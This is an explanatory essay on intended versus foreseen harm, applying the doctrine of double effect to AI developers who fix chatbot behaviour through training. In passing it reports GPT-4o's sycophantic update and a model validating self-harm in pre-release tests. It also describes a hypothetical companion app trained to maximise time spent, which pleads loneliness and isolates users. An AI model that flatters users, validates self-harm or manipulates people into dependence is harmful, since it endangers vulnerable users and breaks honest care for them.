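# Intended and foreseen harm when an AI system's behaviour is fixed by training

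## What is decided in advance when an AI system is trained?

Ethics and criminal law both distinguish intended harm, which an agent aims at as an end or as a means to an end, from foreseen harm, or a side effect, which an agent expects to result from an act but does not aim at. The usual examples involve people who act at a particular moment, such as soldiers, doctors and drivers. An AI developer, meaning the people or company that choose the training data and objectives, test the system and release it, instead determines how the system will respond to situations long before anyone uses it. The developer often has test results showing that some of those responses will be bad. When one of them hurts someone, the decisions behind it may be months old, and the people who made those decisions may never have heard of the victim.

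### Policies, and how training shapes them

A developer settles a system's policy in advance. A policy is the pattern of responses the trained system gives to the situations it meets, often with a probability for each response. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on turning raw language models into assistants, Lambert (2025) formally defines a policy π(a | s) as a function from a situation s to a probability for every available action a. His simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heater on with probability 1 when the room is below 70°F and with probability 0 otherwise. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is a whole reply. Its policy covers an enormous number of possible replies, each with its own probability, so the same message sent twice can get different answers.

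This means that different patterns of failure can produce the same average failure rate. If a chatbot answers badly 1% of the time, every message may have a 1 in 100 chance of getting a bad answer. Or one message in a hundred may have some feature, perhaps an unusual dialect or a very long history, that reliably leads to a bad answer, while the other ninety-nine are safe.

Nobody can write out a chatbot's policy the way an engineer can write the thermostat's in one line, so developers train it. They start from a base model, which has learned to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, mostly from the web. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert shows one completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It gives the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and a law on internet gambling.

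The standard recipe, which OpenAI set out for its InstructGPT model in 2022, has three further steps. First the developer shows the model thousands of questions with good answers, and it learns to imitate them. Then people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and from these comparisons the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a numerical score. In the last step the first model produces answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In symbols, the algorithm looks for the policy π that maximises

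E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

r(x, y) is the reward model's score for reply y to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and replies. D measures how far the policy has drifted from π₀, the model at the start of the step, and β sets how heavily drift is penalised. No term refers to any particular person, and because the main term is an average, a terrible reply to a rare kind of prompt may lower that average only slightly.

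Developers work this way because they can often recognise a better answer without being able to specify the best one. Lambert traces the method to problems that are hard to specify, and notes that it teaches a model what a better response looks like without prescribing a specific one. But the reward is at best a proxy for what the developer wants.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, controls their replies indirectly. In conversations about suicide, for example, it does not write the sentences that a particular person in distress will read. Instead, it rewards appropriate answers during training. It defines "appropriate" partly through feedback from people on how Claude should act, and partly through data it generates from its own ideas about Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts. It also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model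 receives before each conversation on Anthropic's website.

Training on a proxy can also produce behaviour that nobody chose. In spring 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI concluded that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. The company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that desirable qualities such as supportiveness "can have unintended side effects".

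### The steps from training to harm

During training, the developer can still change nearly everything, including the examples, the instructions to the people who compare answers, the reward and the weight β. But the developer does not yet have a finished system to observe.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, contains pre-release test results on suicide and self-harm. On single messages that posed a potential risk, the model gave a harmless reply 99.3% of the time. In longer simulated conversations, it behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases without a system prompt and in 94% on Anthropic's website, which uses one. The margins of error are wide, at 14 and 7 percentage points respectively. Anthropic's reviewers also noticed that the model tended to validate self-harm as a way of coping, by acknowledging that it can bring relief. The company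 added language to the system prompt to discourage this, found that it helped only partially, and released the model. Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported some regressions in the same area for the previous models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and had largely dealt with them through the system prompt as well.

A developer can know at release that a certain kind of bad reply will probably occur without knowing how many people it will hurt. Anthropic's longer conversations used simulated users, whose personas and tactics its experts had specified. The remarks that worried the reviewers came in replies that also discouraged self-harm and pointed towards human help. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that the company picks its test conversations for their difficulty, and that error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

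Tests can also miss a problem. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, its test results looked good on the whole, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, highlighted OpenAI's admission that some expert testers had felt the behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, then changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night and began a full rollback to the earlier version on the Monday.

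As that reversal shows, a developer can still change a system after release if it runs the system on its own computers. A developer that publishes the model for anyone to download gives up most of this control. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that a newer model and extra safeguards had cut the rate of substandard replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but added that in rare cases the model might still not behave as intended. The following spring, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. It reported a 39% improvement in safe responses for suicide and self-harm on tests of risk spread over several conversations. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI commits to keep monitoring these categories after launch and to adjust the safeguards.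 The developer makes a new decision with each update, usually knowing more than it did at the last one. A policy is therefore fixed before a given conversation, but the developer can still revise it for later ones.

When someone in crisis types a message, the system's input contains information about that particular person for the first time. Usually, nobody at the company reads the message before the system replies. Safeguards can still act at this point. Anthropic runs a small separate classifier model over active conversations on its website, and when it detects possible suicidal thoughts, a banner appears with ways to reach a helpline. But the developer also chose the classifier's sensitivity in advance, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its own classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of content and let through material they should have blocked. What the company learns from a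 bad reply can help only with later replies, to the same user or to others.

### Two bombers and four conditions

Philosophers usually explain intention and foresight with two wartime cases, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. A terror bomber attacks a residential district because civilian deaths will weaken the enemy's resolve. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, such as an arms factory, knowing that the explosion will kill civilians nearby. Both expect the same number of deaths with equal certainty.

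The two bombers differ in how the deaths fit into their plans. An end is what an agent ultimately wants, and a means is something the agent brings about in order to get it. Suppose both bombers want to win the war. The terror bomber drops his bombs to kill civilians because he expects the killing to break morale, so the deaths are a means. If everyone in the district survived unhurt, he would have to try something else. The deaths are a side effect for the tactical bomber, whose raid would succeed completely even if the neighbours were all away that night. He might well be relieved if they were. Intention in this sense covers means as well as ends and has little to do with malice, so the terror bomber may intend the deaths even if he regrets every one.

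Many people judge that the first bomber acts wrongly and that the second may be acting permissibly. Double effect is the principle behind that judgement: causing harm as a foreseen side effect can be permissible where causing it as a means or an end would not be. Writers commonly trace it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence so long as the aim is to save one's own life and the force is not excessive. Later Catholic writers turned the idea into four conditions, all of which an act must meet. In plain words:

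1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral, leaving its bad effect aside.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good effect.
4. There is a serious enough reason to allow the bad effect, given how bad it is.

The terror bomber fails the second and third conditions. The tactical bomber meets both, but his raid must still meet the fourth, which depends on what destroying the factory would achieve and how many people would die. Showing that a harm was only foreseen is therefore never enough to justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor may aim only to relieve the pain, but the act is still plainly wrong. Many modern versions of the doctrine also explicitly require people to look for less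 harmful alternatives and to keep the foreseen harm as small as possible. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that this means accepting some extra risk, or giving up some of the benefit, to spare bystanders.

Catholic tradition treats the ban on intentionally killing the innocent as absolute. Some secular versions are looser and require only a stronger justification for harm used as a means than for the same harm as a side effect. Philosophers have long disputed whether this difference should carry any moral weight.

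### The crisis chatbot

The following case and its numbers are invented. A company trains a general-purpose chatbot and releases it. Each year the chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations with people in suicidal crisis. The company has trained it to respond with care and to point people towards help, and it replies well in 99% of these conversations and badly in the other 1%. Each bad reply raises that person's chance of death by 1 in 5,000. The company knows all these figures when it releases the chatbot.

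A million conversations is a realistic number. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 750,000 people a week, based on the 500 million weekly users the company reported that spring.

The 1 in 5,000 figure cannot be checked against the results that OpenAI and Anthropic report, because those results concern the quality of replies and do not measure deaths. The nearest thing to a public estimate came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in an interview that Fortune (2025) reported. He reasoned that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week, and that if a tenth of them use ChatGPT, about 1,500 people a week may have talked to it and then killed themselves anyway. "We probably didn't save their lives," he said. This is a rough guess about people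 who died after using the system. It does not show how many would have lived if the replies had been better, or whether any reply made things worse. The invented case assumes an answer so that the moral question can be discussed before the medical one is settled.

Given the stipulated numbers, the company should expect 10,000 bad replies and, on average, two additional deaths a year. It does not aim at these deaths, and nothing it hopes to achieve depends on them. The chatbot would serve its purpose better if all 10,000 people survived. The company also cannot say who will die. The tactical bomber may not know his victims' names either, but he knows they will be in the streets around the factory. On the day the chatbot is released, some of the people who will get bad replies are not yet in crisis and may never have used it.

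## Is intended harm worse than harm that is only foreseen?

The company in the crisis chatbot example expects two deaths a year but does not intend them. If the principle of double effect is right, this lack of intent counts in the company's favour, though it is not enough to justify the release. Some philosophers reject the principle, while others accept most of its conclusions but doubt that intention explains them.

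### From Aquinas to Foot

Aquinas held that a private citizen may never intend to kill, but may kill an attacker in self-defence. In *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, an article of his *Summa Theologica*, he reconciled these views by observing that one act can have two effects, "only one of which is intended". He classified acts by what the agent intends, so he did not class self-defence with deliberate killing. However, he allowed soldiers and officers of the law to intend to kill for the public good.

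Aquinas did not excuse every unintended death. In his article on killing by chance, he says that someone going about lawful business is not guilty of a death if he took due care, but is guilty if he did not. On this view, a lack of intent to harm would not excuse a developer that released a chatbot without testing it.

Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic philosopher, brought the principle back into English-speaking philosophy in the 1950s and 1960s. She used it to condemn the Allied bombing of whole cities in the Second World War. She also thought people could easily abuse it, as First Things' *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect* recounts. In the seventeenth century, Pascal had accused the Jesuits of one such abuse, in which a person who wants to do something forbidden directs his attention to its good effect and declares the rest unintended. Anscombe held that what someone intends depends on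 the plan he is following, and that he cannot change it by describing it to himself differently.

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, set out the case for the principle before rejecting it. She compared a judge with the driver of a runaway tram. Rioters will kill five hostages unless the judge has someone executed for a crime. He cannot find the culprit, so he can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man. The tram is heading for five men working on the track, and the driver can only steer it onto another track, where there is one man. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one man but the judge must not frame anyone, even though both would be sacrificing one life to save five. Double effect explains the difference by pointing out that the judge needs his victim dead, and would have to find another way to kill him if the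 execution failed, whereas the driver would have no reason to go after the man on the track if he survived.

Foot came to prefer an explanation based on the distinction between negative duties, such as the duty not to injure people, and positive duties to help them. She held that negative duties are generally stricter. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge would be injuring one person in order to help others, which is much harder to defend. To separate her explanation from double effect, she imagined a hospital where making a gas would save five patients but release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth, who cannot be moved. The sixth patient's death would be a side effect, since it does nothing to help save the five, but making the gas still seems wrong. She concluded that intention plays "only a quite subsidiary role" in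 such judgements.

The gas case shows how much double effect leaves unexplained, though it does not refute the principle, which is only that causing harm as a side effect can be permissible. Killing one person as a side effect of saving five is acceptable on the tram track but not in the hospital. The agents' intentions cannot explain the difference, because nobody in either case intends a death.

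Foot also remarks that a country may raise its level of education even if statistics predict that more suicides will follow. This is closer to the chatbot company's position, since neither case has an identifiable victim like the patient in the next room. But in the invented case a bad reply raises a person's risk of death. By Foot's standard that is an injury, so the company cannot say it merely failed to help the two people who died.

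Foot assumed in her essay that a doctor with a scarce drug must save five patients who each need a little of it rather than one who needs it all. In a short reply published directly after the essay, Anscombe answered that if the doctor gives it all to the one, none of the five can say that the doctor owed him the drug, so nobody has been wronged. Her test of who could complain is awkward to apply to a company that cannot say who its victims will be.

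### Why aiming at harm might be worse

Thomas Nagel suggested that someone who aims at an evil, even as a means, lets that evil guide his actions, as the terror bomber does. Jonathan Bennett, a critic of double effect, replied that the tactical bomber also works hard and cleverly at a course of action that he knows will end in civilian deaths. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, thinks Bennett has misdescribed the tactical bomber, who is aiming at the factory and will attack when fewer people are nearby, or use a more accurate bomb, if he can. The terror bomber has reason to choose the time and weapon that will kill more civilians.

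This shows that the two bombers plan differently, but a critic can accept that and still ask why it matters morally. Nagel thought he had no decisive answer. Moschella looks for one in natural law theory, the tradition descending from Aquinas, which holds that life, knowledge, friendship and some other goods are valuable in themselves and that nobody may deliberately damage them. On her account, people form their characters by what they choose, including the means they choose with regret. A spy who kills his girlfriend to protect his cover has willed her death, however sorry he is. People also control their choices more fully than the results. And a ban on causing any damage to these goods would be impossible to obey, since even spending an evening working instead of dining with friends slightly damages friendship.

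The last of these points explains why an absolute ban must have a limit, but not why that limit has to be intention. People could also obey a rule against knowingly causing anyone's death, although they would have to give up nearly all wars and perhaps cars. Moschella accepts that double effect depends on natural law theory, broadly understood, so her defence will not persuade readers who reject that theory.

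Quinn's *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989) offers a rationale that does not depend on natural law. In what he calls direct harmful agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something to further his purpose, and that involvement leads to their harm. In indirect harmful agency, either the agent intends no such involvement or the involvement he intends does not contribute to the harm. The terror bomber, unlike the tactical bomber, needs civilians to be caught in the blast to achieve his purpose.

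Quinn argues that direct harmful agency needs a stronger justification than indirect agency that does the same amount of harm, because it includes an offensive presumption "that the victim is available for one's purposes". The terror bomber treats the civilians as material for his plan. People have rights over their lives, bodies and freedom, and nobody should make them give these up to serve a goal unless they agree. The tactical bomber may care too little about the civilians, but he does not use them. Quinn also thinks exploiting someone is harder to defend than removing someone who is in the way. He does not forbid direct harmful agency absolutely.

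Reibetanz (1998) objects that people can act for exactly the reasons Quinn finds offensive and still seem to act permissibly. If acting for those reasons is always wrong, Quinn's argument condemns acts that double effect was supposed to allow.

### Whether permissibility depends on the agent's mind

The American moral philosophers Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon made a broader objection. Holton (2017) describes Thomson's main example in *We don't torture*. A doctor asks a hospital official whether she may give a dying patient the lethal dose of morphine that he has asked for. Thomson thinks it would be absurd for the official to reply that this depends on what the doctor would be aiming at. The patient's condition and wishes should settle it. Wanting revenge would make the doctor a worse person, but it would not change whether the injection is permissible. Thomson also imagines discovering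 that Eisenhower ordered the Normandy landings to get many of his own troops killed. If the plan was sound, nobody would have had reason to cancel it.

Scanlon distinguishes two uses of moral principles. We can use them to decide whether an act is allowed, or to judge how well someone reasoned in deciding what to do. Suppose a man promises to sell you his house, then sells it to a higher bidder out of greed. His greed is a fault in how he decided, but the sale is wrong because he broke his promise. Scanlon applies the same distinction to bombing in war. The rules of war permit deadly force only when it brings a military advantage, such as destroying weapons, and only when the harm to civilians is as small as possible and in proportion to that advantage. Terror bombing breaks these rules whatever the pilot intends.

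Holton replies that a prosecutor who learned that the doctor had killed purely for revenge should charge her with murder, and that the charge would concern her act, not her character. Murder, torture, theft and fraud are all defined partly by intention, so it makes little sense to say that someone murdered a person inadvertently. Thomson's examples require changing the intention while keeping the act the same, which is often impossible.

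Holton also explains why people need such concepts. People under pressure are good at finding exceptions, so they do better with resolutions made in advance. "We treat detainees as well as circumstances permit" is easy to bend, and a list of banned techniques encourages interrogators to invent new ones. "We don't torture" avoids both problems. But Holton agrees with Thomson about Eisenhower, and he suspects that intention matters little to permissibility where no settled concept applies, as in much of the debate about euthanasia and war. Releasing a chatbot that will give some people harmful replies is at least as unfamiliar a case, so his defence is of limited help.

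Moschella asks why Scanlon's rules of war should allow attacks on factories but forbid attacks on civilians, if killing civilians would end the war sooner. Unless Scanlon can answer without mentioning intention, he has assumed what he needed to prove. She also compares two bystanders who differ only in intention. Each diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards a politician whose policies he thinks harmful. One wants only to save the five, while the other also wants the politician dead. Moschella thinks the second acts wrongly, and asks what each could honestly tell the politician's widower.

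The widower would surely see a difference, but Scanlon can say that the difference is in how the second bystander decided. If the bystander's hatred made pulling the lever impermissible, five people would have to die because of his feelings. Thomson and Scanlon seem to have the stronger argument when the act and its results are the same. In practice they often differ, and Thomson accepts that an intention can be evidence of how someone will carry out a plan. A company that wanted its users to die would have a reason to resist every safety fix, even if its chatbot had the same error rate today as a competitor's.

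### The consequentialist objection

Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, so for them two raids that kill the same people and achieve the same thing are equally right or wrong. They often support this with an argument about responsibility. Helga Kuhse, for example, holds that an agent who freely chooses an outcome that includes a harm over one that does not is equally responsible for the harm whether it is a means or a side effect. She concludes that the two acts are morally alike.

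Oakley and Cocking (1994), in *Consequentialism, Moral Responsibility, and the Intention/Foresight Distinction*, argue that even if people are equally responsible for harm they intend and harm they only foresee, it does not follow that the two are equally wrong. A person can be fully responsible for both breaking a promise and killing someone, but the killing is still worse.

Some consequentialists concede that a person who intends harm may have a worse character than one who only foresees it, although the act is no worse. Oakley and Cocking think these consequentialists cannot consistently say this, and that it would completely separate judgements of people from judgements of what they do. A similar worry arises for Thomson, who is not a consequentialist but also thinks intention matters to how we judge the agent rather than the act.

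Oakley and Cocking's reply removes one argument against the distinction but gives no argument for it. A consequentialist can drop the point about responsibility and still maintain that only outcomes matter. They also do not defend double effect as a whole, which they regard as an inadequate attempt to express something true about intention.

### The closeness problem

Everything so far assumes that we can tell which harms an agent intends. Foot showed how hard this can be with a story about a party of cavers. A fat man leading them out gets stuck in the mouth of the cave while floodwater rises behind him, and the others have a stick of dynamite. Suppose they use it and later say they never intended his death and wanted "only to blow him into small pieces". Nobody would accept this excuse, although it is true in the sense that their plan required an open exit and would have worked just as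 well if he had miraculously survived.

Bennett applied the same reasoning to the terror bomber, who needs the civilians to seem dead until the enemy surrenders. His plan would still have succeeded if they came back to life after the war, so strictly speaking he does not intend their deaths. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, points out that very few plans strictly require anyone to die or suffer, so if agents intend only what their plans strictly require, double effect will forbid almost nothing.

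One repair is to count a harm as intended when it is close enough to what the agent strictly intends, but this requires a standard for how close is close enough. McMahan imagines a person who can stop a murderous attacker only with a flame-thrower at short range. Followers of Aquinas want to say that the defender intends to stop the attacker and merely foresees his death. But burning the attacker is about as close to killing him as bombing civilians is to killing them. A standard on which the terror bomber intends the civilians' deaths may therefore imply that the defender intends the attacker's death too.

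Quinn designed his distinction between direct and indirect agency to avoid this problem. The terror bomber certainly intends the explosion to hit the civilians, and this harms them, so it does not matter whether he also intends their deaths. Likewise, the cavers certainly intend to blast the man out of the hole.

The distinction now covers too many cases. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, describe Jack, who wants to ask Mary out in the library without Sam listening. He sends Sam to a coffeehouse with a made-up story about live music, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Because Jack deliberately involved Sam in something for his own purposes and Sam died as a result, this is direct harmful agency by Quinn's definition, even though Jack did nothing like what the terror bomber did.

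Perhaps the harm has to come from the very aspect of the victim's involvement that was useful to the agent. This would clear Jack, because he only needed Sam out of the library and could have sent him anywhere. But it may also clear the terror bomber, because he only needed the civilians to look dead. As Fischer and colleagues observe, this raises the question of closeness again.

Quinn adds that direct agency is specially objectionable only where the act would infringe someone's rights whatever the intention behind it. This restriction explains why a court may summon people for jury duty, although it uses them and takes away some of their freedom. McMahan tests the restriction with a story in which someone asks a rich uncle to go out in a storm and roll up the car windows, and lightning kills him. In one version the request is innocent, but in the other the person making it stands to inherit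 and is hoping for the lightning. Asking someone to close a car window violates no right, so the restriction excuses both requests, although only the innocent one deserves to be excused.

In 2014 Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless defended a version of Quinn's distinction that applies only to harm the agent foresees, which would let Jack off. In 2015 they reviewed the proposed solutions to the closeness problem and concluded that they fall short. Moschella accepts the narrow account of intention. In her view, someone who pushes a man off a bridge to stop a trolley with his body does not intend his death, but the push is wrong because it is unfair to force him into that role. This gives the right verdict, but it explains the wrong by unfairness instead of intention.

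The chatbot company is a borderline case for Quinn. It wants people to use its product, and any harm reaches them through that use, so on a loose reading its agency is direct. But the users start the conversations, and the company gains nothing from what makes a reply harmful. It would be harder to separate the company's gain from the harm if training had rewarded the feature of the replies that hurts people.

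### Judging that a harm was intentional

Much of the evidence for double effect consists of people's reactions to cases, and moral disapproval can influence how they describe a case. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a short story. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. The second version replaced "harm" with "help". Of those who read the first version, 82% said that the chairman intentionally harmed the environment, but only 23% of those who read the second said that he intentionally helped it.

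Later experiments found the same pattern for knowledge. In 2010, James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter asked people whether the chairman knew what would happen to the environment. On a scale from −3 to 3, agreement averaged 2.25 for harm and 0.91 for help, although he had the same information in both stories. When Beebe and Mark Jensen had people choose between the two answers, 68% said he knew in the harm story and 16% in the help story. People even agreed more strongly that he knew the programme would do harm when he had heard of only a slight chance of it (1.15) than that he knew it would help when he had heard of a very strong chance (0.3). They may have taken the question to be whether he knew that harm was possible.

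These findings are a problem for anyone who relies on intuitions about paired cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who diverts a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. People may be inclined to say that this person intended the workman's death, but that someone who diverted the trolley to save five lives did not, even though the death plays the same part in both plans. If people call a harm intended because they already condemn the act, the intention cannot explain why they condemn it.

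But Knobe asked whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, which is not quite the same as asking whether he aimed at the harm. He did not aim at it by the definition used in the double effect debate, because his profits did not depend on it. We can usually tell what someone aimed at from their plan, without first deciding whether they acted wrongly, although the closeness problem makes some plans hard to interpret. The experiments therefore leave open whether aiming at harm is worse than only foreseeing it. They give a reason for caution, though, when the public or a jury says that a company harmed people intentionally or knew that it would.

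### Permissibility and blame

Double effect is a principle about what people may do, and its defenders need not claim that foreseen harm is less blameworthy. Foot illustrates this with merchants who sold poisonous oil for cooking and gravediggers who passed on the same oil to create work. Only the gravediggers needed anyone to die. She regards both groups as murderers, and notes that a supporter of double effect can think them equally wicked. Moschella likewise considers two arsonists equally culpable when one is paid to burn down a building and knows that someone inside will die, and the other is paid to kill that person by burning it down. Both regret the death but want the money more.

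In *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’*, Roughley argues that writers on the subject have often conflated the claim that causing a harm can be permissible when the agent merely accepts it with the claim that such a harm is less attributable to the agent. He rejects both claims. Someone who drinks gin to get drunk, knowing that she risks a hangover, accepts that risk as part of a package she has chosen, rather than just predicting the hangover. He thinks the intuitions behind double effect are better explained by how likely the agent thought the harm was and by her attitude to it.

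Whether or not he is right to reject both claims, they should be assessed separately. Thomson's vengeful doctor may do something permissible and still deserve condemnation. A developer that honestly and reasonably misread its test results might release a system it should have held back, yet deserve little blame. In the crisis chatbot example, whether the company may release the system depends on how much good the million conversations do, whether a safer version is available, and whether it is fair to expose these users to the risk. How much blame the company deserves depends on what it knew about the 10,000 bad replies, how seriously it took them, and what it did to reduce them.

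## What does a developer intend when training produces harmful behaviour?

Nothing in the crisis chatbot company's plan depends on the deaths it expects. Other developers' plans rely on the harm, or aim at something that is hard to separate from it. There are at least five possibilities, each with an invented example:

1. The harm is the goal. A man who hates a religious minority trains a chatbot to befriend its members online and then torment them.
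2. The harmful behaviour is a means. A fraudster trains a voice bot to frighten pensioners, because frightened people hand over their savings.
3. The harm is a known by-product of the training objective. A company rewards a medical chatbot for short answers, because patients stop reading long ones. Its tests show that short answers more often leave out warnings about dangerous combinations of drugs.
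4. The developer tolerates a measured failure rate. This is what the crisis chatbot company does.
5. The behaviour surprises everyone. A tutoring chatbot learns from essays that teachers have marked, and it turns out to discourage pupils who write in a regional dialect. Nobody had guessed this or tested for it.

The developers of the medical chatbot and the crisis chatbot both expect harm, but from different sources. Rewarding the medical chatbot more strongly for brevity would cause more harm, whereas giving the crisis chatbot more of its current training would probably make it safer. A company that keeps raising the reward for brevity is knowingly increasing the harm, even though it doesn't aim to cause it.

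### The counterfactual test

Philosophers often use a counterfactual test to separate intended harm from foreseen harm. Kamm (2025) sets it out for acts of war in *Intention and Genocide*, but it works for any plan. The test applies to an act that the agent expects to cause some harm. If the act would not cause that harm after all, would this give the agent any reason to drop it, or to switch to an act that did? If so, the agent intends the harm; otherwise, the agent only foresees it, however certain the harm is.

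In Kamm's example, a state's commanders are about to bomb enemy soldiers when they learn that the civilians nearby will escape unhurt. If this gives them a reason to call off the raid, or to choose an equally useful target with civilians close by, they intended to harm civilians.

Under this test, an agent intends a harm if it is one of his reasons for acting, even if he would have acted the same way without it. Suppose the man who torments the minority also sells the personal data his chatbot collects. He might keep the chatbot running for the sales even if it upset nobody, but the suffering is still one of his reasons for running it, so he intends both.

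The fraudster also intends to frighten people, because if the pensioners stayed calm, they would keep their money and he would have to retrain his bot. The company behind the medical chatbot only foresees the harm, since it would be glad if its short answers never left out an important warning. The crisis chatbot company would likewise have no reason to change anything if its 10,000 bad replies hurt nobody. This would be true even if it had turned down an expensive safety fix, because its aim would have been to save money, and the deaths don't help it do that. Turning down the fix might be a terrible decision, but it would not show that the company intended the deaths.

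The test is unnecessary for the tutoring chatbot, because its developer did not even foresee the harm. But once a teacher reports the problem, anyone who decides to keep the system running foresees the harm.

The test of whether a developer intended a harm is whether its actual plan would still work without that harm. Its willingness to reach the same goal some other way does little to show that the harm was unintended. A fraudster who takes pensioners' savings would probably be just as happy if they gave him the money willingly, but his actual plan would fail without the harm.

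Kamm acknowledges that outsiders can rarely see an agent's reasons directly. She suggests looking at records of how people reached their decisions, and at whether they repeatedly chose the more harmful of two equally effective options. Developers often compare several versions of a model before release, so their records might show such a pattern.

### A companion app trained to maximise time spent

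The test is harder to apply to a hypothetical company that sells advertising in an AI companion app. The company trains the model by rewarding it for the number of minutes each user spends with it over a month. When people try to leave, the trained app says it will be lonely, and it discourages them from confiding in anyone else. Some users become so dependent on it that they cannot stop when they want to, and they lose touch with their friends. The company sees all this in its tests and releases the app.

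Whether the company intends the harm depends on which harm one imagines removed. Suppose dependent users kept their friends but still could not stop using the app. The company would earn as much as before and have no reason to change anything. If users could instead stop whenever they wanted, many would, minutes of use would fall, and the company would have a reason to retrain the app. So the company seems to intend that users be unable to stop, but only to foresee that they lose friends.

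The company could reply that it only wants minutes of use, and that some of them happen to come from people who cannot stop. This sounds like the claim of Foot's cavers that they wanted only to blow the man into small pieces. A dependent user wishes she were spending her extra minutes elsewhere, so it is hard to see how the company could aim at those minutes without aiming to keep her there against her wishes. On Quinn's view the question would matter less, because the company clearly intends the user to stay and staying harms her.

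The order of events might help the company's case. People may use the app a lot at first because it is fun and become dependent only later, so dependence would begin as a side effect. But it would also keep people using the app, and without it the company might not find the business worth running.

Kamm discusses a similar problem, in which bombing a military facility is worthwhile only because the local community will be too busy grieving for its dead to rebuild quickly. If nobody were going to die, the attackers would call off the raid, so by the counterfactual test they intend the deaths. Kamm thinks this is a mistake, because the attackers bomb because the deaths will happen, but not in order to make them happen. She compares them to someone who decides to go on living because he will not be in pain, even though freedom from pain need not be what he lives for.

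To tell the two apart, she also asks what the attackers would do if they destroyed the facility and then discovered that the civilians had survived. If they wouldn't do something extra to kill them, even if it were easy, safe and undetectable, they never intended the deaths. Similarly, the company might find that users enjoy the app but drift away after a month. If it would then add the pleas of loneliness to keep them, it is aiming at dependence. If it would accept lower profits or close the app, dependence was only a condition of staying in business.

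Training complicates the question of what a developer intends, because it can produce harmful behaviour that nobody chose. A company might train a chat app with a reward for the time people spend online. If ordinary conversation does not keep them there, more training on the same reward may well produce something that does, such as pleading with them to stay. If the company did not foresee the pleading when it first trained the app, it did not intend it. But once its staff have read the conversations, they know that the pleading keeps people online. If they keep it for that reason, they have adopted it as a means.

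Some cases will remain unclear. A company might know that dependence accounts for some of the minutes users spend on its product, but never have measured how many or considered what it would do without them. It may then have no settled plan from which to answer Kamm's questions.

### General intentions

The companion company can intend to keep its users online even though nobody there has any particular user in mind, because people often have general intentions. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) describes how plans settle practical questions, raise further questions about means, and rule out some options, and he says general policies can guide people in the same way. Owens (2017), in *Habitual agency*, defines a policy as an intention to do, or avoid doing, a certain type of thing in certain circumstances. For example, someone can adopt a policy of running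 every lunchtime for the sake of his health without thinking about next Tuesday's run. He might instead develop a habit of walking every day without ever having a reason for the whole pattern, if he goes out for the sunshine on Monday and to escape a family row on Wednesday.

Owens uses "policy" to mean a kind of intention, called a general intention here for clarity. A trained system's policy, by contrast, includes many responses that the developer never wanted or imagined. The crisis chatbot company has a general intention that its system should respond with care to everyone in crisis. The system's bad replies are part of its policy, but they fail to carry out that intention.

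Two systems could have the same policy while their developers intended different things. Suppose a competitor makes its chatbot withhold a helpline number from a random 1% of people in crisis, to find out whether the number helps. Its chatbot might give the same replies as the first company's, with the same probabilities. But the competitor intends every reply that omits the number, and would have a reason to correct its system if the chatbot started giving those people the number. It may not intend any resulting deaths, since its experiment would be just as informative if nobody came to harm.

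Intending to harm someone or other is also different from intending to harm a particular person. Suppose an extortionist poisons one jar of jam in a supermarket so that the owners will pay him to stop. He intends someone to be poisoned, because his plan may fail if nobody falls ill. But he does not intend to poison any particular customer, such as Mrs Lee, because if she leaves the jar on the shelf, another customer will buy it and his plan will work just as well.

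If Mrs Lee does buy the jar, though, the extortionist can hardly say that he poisoned her unintentionally. Hurd and Moore (2002), in *Negligence in the Air*, explain that judging whether someone caused a harm intentionally involves matching the particular harm to the type of harm they intended. Mrs Lee's poisoning is an instance of the type the extortionist intended, but a cut foot from dropping the jar would not have been.

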